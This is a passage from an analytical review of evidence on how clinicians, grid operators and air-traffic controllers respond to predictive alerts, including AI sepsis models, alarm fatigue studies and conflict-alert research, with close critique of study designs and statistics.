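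*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a trial with a better design. A German hospital randomly assigned patients having major facial surgery to usual care, a treatment protocol alone, or the same protocol guided by the index. Comparing the last two groups isolates what the prediction adds to the protocol, but with 25 patients planned per group, the trial could detect only large differences. A fourth group, given the protocol and a simple alarm at 72 mmHg, would also test whether the index guides treatment better than current blood pressure does.

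### Comparisons without random assignment

Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, by comparing 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the alerts started with 1,152 from the five months afterwards. Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The widely quoted reduction of 1.9 percentage points is larger because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on this predicted rise. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

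The share of patients who received the full package of sepsis care was 5 percentage points higher than predicted. Even if that care had prevented every death among those extra patients, it would explain only about 0.6 points of the estimated 1.9-point fall in overall mortality. Earlier antibiotics for other patients may account for some of the rest. The true fall may also be much smaller than 1.9 points, since the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm from unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis.

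A comparison group from the same period can change a study's result considerably. According to the nursing review, Verma and colleagues found lower mortality after their hospital introduced a machine-learning tool. When they also accounted for changes among patients not exposed to the tool, the estimate was so imprecise that it was consistent with no effect.

Researchers can also compare patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, made this comparison with data from 9,938 patients at one hospital. They estimated that the alert system reduced the combined rate of emergency-team calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. This design is more convincing than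 a before-and-after comparison, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold. Fewer transfers may also not always be better, since in the CONCERN trial transfers rose while recorded deaths fell.

The results of studies on kidney alerts can depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* covers ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials had less favourable results and suggested possible harm in some groups.

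### Why answered alerts look better than unanswered ones

TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, is the best-known example of an alert that clinicians usually answered. Over two years it screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591, including 82% of those with sepsis. About a quarter of the alerts were correct. Doctors and other senior clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they judged.

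Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis by the criteria applied later, and the totals imply about 25% for patients who did not. The difference is good evidence that they were using judgement, but they still dismissed more than a quarter of the correct alerts they evaluated. They were less likely to answer promptly after a day with many alerts. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could a busy ward. Clinicians who had recently used the system were more likely to answer.

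Patients with sepsis got antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert was dismissed or went unanswered. Boussina and colleagues cite an analysis in which confirmed alerts were also associated with lower mortality. Neither result shows that answering an alert quickly saves lives, because a doctor who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it and would often have ordered antibiotics soon without any alert.

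The patients also differ. Clinicians dismissed alerts more often when a patient with sepsis lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. In this invented example, answering an alert has no effect at all on survival:

| Patients with sepsis | Risk of dying | Alert answered quickly | Alert answered late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with clear signs | 10% | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
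| 100 with unclear signs | 20% | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| All 200 | 15% | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13.3%) | 80 patients, 14 deaths (17.5%) |

Mortality is about four percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff answered quickly, but only because staff answered faster when the signs were clear. Researchers can adjust for differences in the medical record, but not for bedside impressions that doctors did not record.

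The COMPOSER data may show the same problem. Patients whose nurse said they would tell the doctor immediately got antibiotics much sooner than those whose nurse apparently closed the alert without replying. Patients whose nurse replied that there was no suspicion of infection also got antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than the no-reply group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. That reply is unlikely to have sped up treatment, so the patients or nurses probably differed in some way that the adjustment missed.

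Timing can also make responding to an alert look more effective than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of 2,906 ward patients who triggered alerts, compared those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count in the second group, because patients had to go without an arrest until staff reached them to count in the first. Randomly assigning who gets a visible alert, and counting every patient in their assigned group, avoids both problems.

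### When a trial finds no benefit

If the predictions are poor, patients will gain little even if staff respond to every alert. A trial can check the predictions by hiding the alerts for a control group and recording how often the predicted event follows. When staff can see the alerts, effective treatment may prevent the event and make a correct alert look false.

If staff don't change what they do after an alert, a trial can't show whether a better response would have helped. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson's group in which doctors and pharmacists received automatic pages about kidney injury in 1,201 patients. They managed these patients no differently from the 1,192 in the control group, and outcomes were no better. Clearer advice or alerting different staff might help in such a hospital, but a more accurate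 model probably wouldn't, because the warning was already based on a blood test.

Sometimes staff respond to alerts and patients still do no better. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, doctors received a page when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. Among 1,377 patients, the pages increased the share who received all of it from 17.1% to 22.7%, yet 8.4% died with the pages and 8.3% without them. The extra treatment may have made no difference to these patients, but the trial was too small to tell. Only about 6 in 100 patients received full treatment because of a page, so even if it had halved their risk of dying, overall mortality would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points. Detecting this difference would take more than 200,000 patients in each group.

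## Records of alarms, overrides and response times in hospitals

Bedside monitors log each alarm, and electronic health records log each on-screen alert and how the user closed it. These logs cover months or years of ordinary work, but nobody assigns alarms to nurses at random, so if nurses who get more alarms respond more slowly, there can be several causes. Most logged alerts are monitor alarms or prescribing messages, because predictive alerts are newer and much rarer.

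### How many alarms there are

Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and sometimes as many as 1,503, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes both figures to a 2024 article by Lobo and colleagues about the adult unit of one hospital in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, and a single unit is a weak basis for a statement about intensive care in general.

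Other counts differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, logged alarms for all 461 patients in five intensive care units during one month. Ley (2015), summarising the study, gives a total of 2,558,760 alarms, and 187 audible alarms per bed a day, or about one every eight minutes. The total includes silent messages on a screen, which made up most of the alarms. With an average of 65.9 patients in the units, it works out at about 1,250 alarms per patient per day.

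German records show lower alarm rates. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* reports a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight Berlin units, and patients with a pressure sensor inside an artery were much more likely to have a high rate. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* reports an average of 152.5 per bed per day in a single unit. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore averaged 350 per bed per day, but one intensive care unit had 771, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*.

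Liu and colleagues also write that over 80% of alarms are non-actionable, citing two studies. One is a 2010 study of intensive care by Siebig and colleagues. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a video study of children, is the other. It found that 87% of alarms about a child's condition were non-actionable in intensive care and 99% on a general ward. Bonafide and colleagues also cite older studies that put the share of irrelevant alarms in adult intensive care at over 70%.

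In the children's intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 76% of alarms correctly reflected the patient's condition, but only 13% needed treatment or a second opinion. Heart-rate alarms there were correct 95% of the time but needed action only 1% of the time. On the ward, only 39% of alarms were correct, and many of the false ones came from problems such as a child moving. Better sensors could therefore remove many alarms on the ward but far fewer in intensive care, where most unnecessary alarms occur when a sick child's readings cross the alarm limits harmlessly.

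Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a general children's ward in the United States did not respond to 67% of alarms, and often judged that the child needed no further assessment or treatment.

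### Nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children, using up to six cameras in each room. They analysed alarms that could signal a life-threatening problem and sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured response time until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. For each alarm, they also counted the non-actionable alarms the same child had triggered in the previous two hours.

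| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms analysed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until they had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care: 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care: 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward: 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward: 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward: 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

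In intensive care, nurses' median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. If the earlier alarms had made nurses less attentive in general, the median on the ward should have risen too.

The association is real, but alarm fatigue is only one explanation for it. Bonafide and colleagues counted only alarms from the same child, so a nurse may have learned that this child's alarms needed no action. That is usually correct on a ward where 99% of alarms are non-actionable. Showing fatigue would require evidence that nurses also responded more slowly to a different child. Children with many alarms may also be sicker or have busier nurses, and the study was too small to adjust for either. Slow responses can also cause the alarms. If a sensor comes loose while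 the nurse is busy with another patient, it may keep setting off alarms until someone reattaches it, and the nurse will respond late to all of them.

The same group later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They were also faster when they had only one patient and when no family member was at the bedside. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes.

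The hospital takes the fast response to actionable alarms as a sign that nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. That is probably right, though the definition of "actionable" may exaggerate their skill. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. If the later study used the same rule, an alarm that a nurse reached quickly was more likely to lead to treatment, and so to count as actionable, than one that stopped before anyone arrived.

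Nurses with less than a year's experience also responded faster than more experienced nurses. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, because new nurses have heard fewer alarms, and Bonafide and colleagues suggest that exposure over years may matter more than exposure over hours. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at recognising alarms that can wait. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the two groups on actionable alarms alone, and even hundreds of hours of video contain few of these.

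Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. Nurses get more tired during a shift whether or not they hear alarms, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of the alarms either.

Emergency-department staff seem to delay confirming less urgent alarms when there are more alarms to handle. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took about 21 seconds longer to confirm a low-severity alarm but less than a second longer to confirm a high-severity one. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so these times don't show how soon the patient got attention.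 Still, staff seem to have been prioritising urgent alarms rather than becoming less responsive to alarms in general.

### Repeated reminders

People can stop responding to on-screen alerts because they have too much to sort through, or because they have seen the same message too often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care clinics in and around New York. The clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

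Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference. This is weak evidence that workload has no effect, because a part-time doctor can have few visits a year and still be rushed at every one.

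Low acceptance could cause reminders to be repeated, as well as result from repetition. A clinician who accepts a flu vaccine reminder and gives the injection does not need another that year, while one who overrides it may see it again at the next visit. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This could mean that repetition irritates people, or that a doctor who had a good reason to decline the first time still had it later.

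Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall as people got used to them. Only one showed this pattern, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because by late in the season more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

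Even if these results are correct, they don't transfer easily to sepsis alerts. A primary-care doctor can safely put off a vaccine reminder until the next visit. The typical clinician in the study also received more than 4,000 reminders a year, while the San Diego nurses received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month.

### How often Epic's sepsis alerts are right

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Outside researchers then obtained C-statistics for it ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and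 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They chose the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which made the systems easier to compare. The results for the new version were:

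| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold per case of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

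The new version did better than the original in every system. At the same sensitivity, the original's PPV was between 7% and 14%. The base rate also affected PPV. MetroHealth had the highest C-statistic but a lower PPV than Oregon, where the model ranked patients less accurately but sepsis was more than three times as common.

The share of alerts that are correct (the PPV) depends heavily on what counts as one alert. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. At Michigan, about one in eight alerts is correct if nurses get one alert per hospital stay. If every high score triggers a new alert and only sepsis within the next four hours counts, one in 69 is correct. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most would still be false.

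The 60% sensitivity also overstates how much sepsis the model catches. In the first hour, the model isn't reliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before having a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there and between 48% and 54% in the other systems. A nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alert soon after a patient arrives is relying on a model that may not yet have a usable score.

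Some missed cases don't appear in such a study. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having it. If the software gave no alert either, that counts as a correct result. The same rule can make a false alarm count as correct, if a nurse trusts the alert and a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics because of it. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, since recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced and all four health systems had already been using the old one.

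### Measuring alarm fatigue

Ancker and colleagues report that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of on-screen alerts in published studies. High override rates can occur without alarm fatigue, although people often cite them as evidence of it. If only 13% of alerts are correct (a positive predictive value of 13%), staff who responded perfectly would override the other 87%.

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct (a PPV of 20%). Nurses on ward A examine every patient, respond to the 200 correct alerts and override the 800 false ones. Nurses on ward B override 800 alerts at random without looking. Both wards have an override rate of 80%, but ward B's nurses dismissed about 160 alerts for patients who needed help. To distinguish the wards, the hospital has to judge whether each override was right. Clinicians using TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, fell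 between these extremes, since they confirmed a much larger share of the correct alerts than of the false ones.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors and found that only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures people's exposure to alerts but not how they react. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

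Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses. A hospital could have clinicians review a sample of alerts soon after launch, record how often staff responded appropriately, and repeat the review every few months. If staff answered 90% of correct alerts at first and 60% a year later, that would suggest fatigue, whereas a constant override rate of 80% would not.

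They also suggest comparing different kinds of alert, because fatigue should make people dismiss all of them at similar rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have misjudged how serious those interactions were, or the alerts may have been unclear about the danger, and sending fewer alerts would fix neither problem.

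The proposed measure is much better than an override rate, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to review each sampled alert, preferably without knowing what happened to the patient. It also needs a baseline from before staff tired of the alerts, which no longer exists for bedside monitors that have been sounding for decades. Staff may also respond less when PPV drops or their workload rises, so a hospital would have to track both over the same period.

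### What nurses and doctors say

Interviews can reveal why someone ignored a warning. Liu and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers at a Beijing hospital. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*.

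The nurses' accounts of how they prioritize alarms mostly match the logs. Nurses in Beijing said they responded faster to sicker patients and to alarms with serious possible consequences, and let others wait when they were busy. One said that coughs set off ventilator alarms, which stop before anyone arrives, so staff gradually pay less attention. This fits the Kenyan data, and it describes learning from experience at least as much as exhaustion.

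Experience seems to help nurses manage alarms, but it may also dull their response to them. Some nurses interviewed by Zhu and colleagues said that newcomers might not notice an alarm right beside them, or would drop everything for a trivial one. With practice, they learned to identify a device by its sound and to replace an infusion before the pump ran out and triggered an alarm. Yet one nurse described becoming "immune" to the sounds after a long time in the unit, and others reported headaches and trouble sleeping. Video can show that experienced nurses take longer to respond, but not whether a nurse has correctly judged that an alarm can wait or has stopped noticing it.

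The Australian doctors used "alert fatigue" to describe several experiences. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert, sometimes they dismissed it after a glance, and sometimes they read it properly but found the effort frustrating. A doctor who reads every alert but resents doing so may still have a perfect response rate. Newton and colleagues report that some doctors overrode alerts without feeling tired of them, because they had never relied on them. The team therefore wants researchers to ask clinicians about fatigue as well as count their responses.

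The doctors also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for some other purpose. Nurses in San Diego closed few of their sepsis alerts without replying, although those alerts also appear when a chart is open. This may be because the alerts were rare or because nurses could pass the problem to a doctor from the same window.

These interviews can't show how common any of this is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nurses with worse alarm fatigue may have been more willing to take part. The interviewers also asked directly about alarm fatigue and its causes, which invites people to describe their work in those terms.

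Interviews can uncover behaviour that makes alarm logs misleading. One nurse told Zhu and colleagues that coworkers sometimes turned off blood-pressure monitoring so that the machine would not sound even if the pressure fell dangerously low. A manager in Beijing said that a nurse had silenced a monitor after a patient died, and that the next patient was connected to it with the alarm still off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, also found reports of staff deliberately disabling alarms. Alarms that are switched off never enter the log, so a ward where staff disable them can appear to have fewer alarms and faster responses than a ward where staff leave them on.

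Over-reliance is even harder to find in these records. Logs include every alarm that a nurse ignored, but they don't record when staff left a patient unchecked because the monitor was quiet.

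## Records and surveys from power-grid and air-traffic control rooms

Grid companies log control-room alarms much as hospitals log bedside ones, but published analyses count the alarms without tracking how operators responded. The best field evidence on responses comes from air-traffic control, where researchers have compared collision warnings with radar tracks and radio recordings.

### Alarm loads on the grid

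Industrial companies usually judge their alarm loads against two documents. The first is EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999 and that is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The second is ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009. ABB, a supplier of control systems, summarises the reasoning behind EEMUA 191 by saying that people can absorb only so many alarms, and that if the rate stays too high for long, they will probably overlook important ones and may end up ignoring the whole system.

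Under the standard's targets, as reported by Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017) in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*, 150 alarms a day is an acceptable load and 300 is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood is a ten-minute period with ten or more alarms.

A conference presentation from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, helps explain these limits. An operator has to read the alarm, acknowledge it, find the right screen, decide whether the problem is real, work out what to do, do it, and watch the result. According to the presentation, this takes at least a few minutes. If each alarm takes five minutes, one person can handle 288 a day by doing nothing else, so a load of 300 leaves no time for other work.

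Bhatt and colleagues also present six months of data from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout. The desk received an average of 786 alarms a day, more than two and a half times the maximum. Even the quietest day, with 170 alarms, was above the acceptable level. On the busiest day it received 6,467, or one every 13 seconds.

The true average may be higher still, because the desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days, or about 1,520 a day. The lower figure probably leaves out messages that a reading has returned to normal, which made up almost half the total.

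The desk was in an alarm flood 26.3% of the time, or more than six hours a day. Spread evenly, 786 alarms a day would mean five or six every ten minutes and never cause a flood, so they must have arrived in bursts, which a daily average doesn't show. ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, warns industrial plants that removing unnecessary alarms can lower the average without helping the operator during a flood, when help matters most.

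Many of FirstEnergy's alarms had little to do with the flow of power. Over a third concerned communications equipment, and one device at one substation produced more than a tenth of the total. The company's staff concluded that they were asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore.

Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, found a similar problem in a control room for local distribution lines at OG&E, an Oklahoma utility. They examined alarms from two types of recloser, a switch that cuts the power when it detects a fault and then tries to restore it. Engineers and senior operators reviewed the messages each type can send and decided which called for action.

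| January to May 2023 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: all alarms | 2,728 | 15,531 | 3,736 | 2,981 | 184,782 |
| Type 1: actionable | 1,069 | 1,774 | 1,237 | 1,061 | 1,057 |
| Type 2: all alarms | 15,924 | 14,409 | 24,578 | 9,724 | 14,384 |
| Type 2: actionable | 423 | 138 | 158 | 64 | 336 |

Alarms of the first type rose about 60-fold between April and May, while the number that were actionable hardly changed. Only 1.4% of alarms of the second type were actionable over the five months. Hemmati and colleagues attribute some of the large spikes in January to local storms and lost communications. An operator would therefore have had the most messages to sort through when a storm was also causing real faults.

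"Actionable" here describes a type of message. Unlike Bonafide's team with the hospital videos, the engineers did not check whether each alarm needed a response at the time, so the true share of actionable alarms could be lower. The log can also overstate how many alarms operators saw. Voltage regulators produced 92.9% of the alarms logged in January, over a million, but these cleared too quickly to appear on the operators' screens. Hemmati and colleagues left them out of the later analysis.

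These records show that grid operators can receive far more alarms than the guidelines allow. Neither company reported whether operators missed important alarms or became slower to answer them, so the records don't establish whether the operators had alarm fatigue. Hemmati and colleagues call alarm fatigue a leading contributor to switching errors across the industry, but they give no data on it.

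The targets are also an uncertain guide to how many alarms a grid operator can handle. The trade journal Power Magazine describes EEMUA 191 as vague about how to apply it to particular facilities such as power stations, and grid control rooms differ even more than power stations do from the chemical plants where engineers commonly use these targets. The targets also ignore whether alarms are useful, so a desk with 140 pointless alarms a day would meet them and one with 320 useful alarms would not.

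### What grid staff expect from AI

Surveys show where grid companies want to use AI, but contain little about how operators behave once they have it. CIGRE surveyed 109 people from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of whom worked for system operators. Its working group then picked five uses to study in detail, including forecasts of renewable output, relief of overloaded lines, and an assistant for handling alarms. The group's concern about over-reliance came from a World Economic Forum warning about the shrinking role of human judgement in finance, not from anything the group had observed in control rooms.

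In *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, Marot (2024) analysed what appears to be the same survey. Marot, who led the CIGRE group, concluded that system operators need to change how they do research and development so they can develop AI faster while still testing it thoroughly.

In September 2024, six system operators from Australia, Britain, California, Denmark, Ireland and Texas met to compare their work on AI. According to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), most were still exploring its use in operations. *Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2025) describes an early alarm tool from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. An operator types a question about past alarms, and a language model turns it into a database query and writes a short answer from the results. The obstacles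 Singhvi lists include made-up answers and alarm messages full of abbreviations that standard models don't recognise. The tool is meant to help operators understand alarms they already have, so even if it works well, it won't show how they respond to predictions.

For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed operators and other experts in power production and transmission about how they expected control-room work to change. They said a less predictable grid had already given operators more to do and less time to simply monitor. But they expected automation to make the work more passive, which would cause difficulties when a system failed. Operators at transmission companies wanted more automation because the grid had become so complex, though their experience with earlier tools made them unsure whether new ones would work.

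In the Nordic balancing market, staff have mostly called on reserve power by telephone, but an automated system is taking over the job. Operators who make the calls know which reserves are in use and why. When they supervise the automated system instead, they have to work this out from a screen. Svensson's participants expected operators to need regular practice at running the system by hand. Their concern is close to Bainbridge's and comes from people who know the work, but it is a prediction. Testing whether operators become more passive would require observing them before and after the change.

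Regulators have only begun to ask what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every AI system in their operations and disclose their policies for using AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission had only opened an inquiry, though the article's headline calls it an audit and mentions a risk in "growing dependency". The commission's concerns included made-up outputs, wrong settings, cyberattacks, and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and that a state official called possible AI failures a new category of risk.

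New York officials and companies named uses for AI that include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and answering customers. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October. They want details of how people oversee each system, which could show who is supposed to check its output. Finding out whether they do would take observation or usage logs.

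No published study appears to measure how grid operators respond to predictive AI alerts in live operation. The nearest evidence comes from the GridOptions usability test and the Pacific Northwest laboratory's pilot with one participant, neither of which measured decisions on a live grid. A grid company could fill this gap by recording each alert and the operator's response. Engineers could then rerun the calculation with the actual weather and network conditions to check whether the alert was correct. Without such a study, any estimate of how often grid operators ignore correct predictions has to come from another field.

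### False conflict alerts in air-traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air-traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. It is predictive because it can appear while the aircraft are still a safe distance apart. If false alarms generally make people ignore true ones (the cry-wolf effect), controllers who get more false alerts should miss more real conflicts or respond to them later.

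Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in 495 alerts from five American centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true. These controllers weren't slower to respond either, so they seem to have been ignoring alerts that didn't matter.

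This is the strongest field evidence against the idea that false alarms always produce a cry-wolf effect. It comes from professionals doing their normal work, and it separates responses to true alerts from responses to false ones, which most hospital records do not. But it compares false-alert rates across only five centres. A correlation between five averages has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate cry-wolf effect.

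The alerts were also much more accurate than most of the hospital alerts described earlier. Their PPV ranged from 42% at the worst centre to 72% at the best, compared with about 20% for the San Diego sepsis alert. Controllers might keep answering alerts that are right half the time but stop if only one in five were right.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a far less accurate system in West African airspace. Three experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in 2023 and judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6%. In 229 cases, only one aircraft was present. The software had combined its radar and satellite-based positions badly and warned of a possible collision between the aircraft and its own duplicate.

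Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey there, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27%, about seven people, said they simply suppressed them. These self-reports come from a small group, but they are consistent with the theory that people stop answering alerts that are wrong often enough. Controllers can hardly have suppressed the alerts because there were too many, since the whole airspace produced about one a day. No incidents occurred, perhaps because controllers had other, more accurate alerts. The study could not measure whether controllers had become worse at answering true conflict alerts, because there were only two in 11 months.

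### What controllers did before the alert

Wickens and colleagues suggest that controllers coped with false alerts because they could see conflicts developing and often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), supports this with radio recordings surrounding 607 conflict alerts. When controllers responded to an aircraft, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. When they warned a pilot about nearby traffic before the alert, they typically did so about a minute and a half ahead of it.

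The recordings also show a weakness in using radar to judge responses. Wickens and colleagues counted a response when an aircraft changed its path, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the conference version of their study. But most of the responses Allendoerfer and colleagues heard were warnings to pilots about other traffic, and only about a third of the aircraft received an instruction such as a turn or a climb. Radar would therefore not distinguish a controller who warned both pilots but left them on course from one who did nothing.

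Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres handling traffic between airports and 44% at facilities handling traffic near airports. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted all the unanswered alerts as nuisance alerts because none led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close. Many probably were nuisance alerts, since about half the aircraft in alerts between airports were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements, and 31% of the alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a response to have ended them.

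However, the rule can identify a careless non-response only if it ended badly. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the larger sample led to an error. Even if one alert in 1,000 normally led to an error, a sample of that size would contain no errors about a fifth of the time. Ignored alerts could therefore be a rare but serious danger that neither study was large enough to detect.

AIN's *NTSB* (2006) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board expressed serious concern about how well controller alerts worked after studying 11 accidents between December 2002 and February 2006. The FAA commissioned a separate study because controllers in several recent incidents seemed not to have responded properly. Accidents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often controllers respond correctly or whether earlier false alerts caused them to miss a true one.

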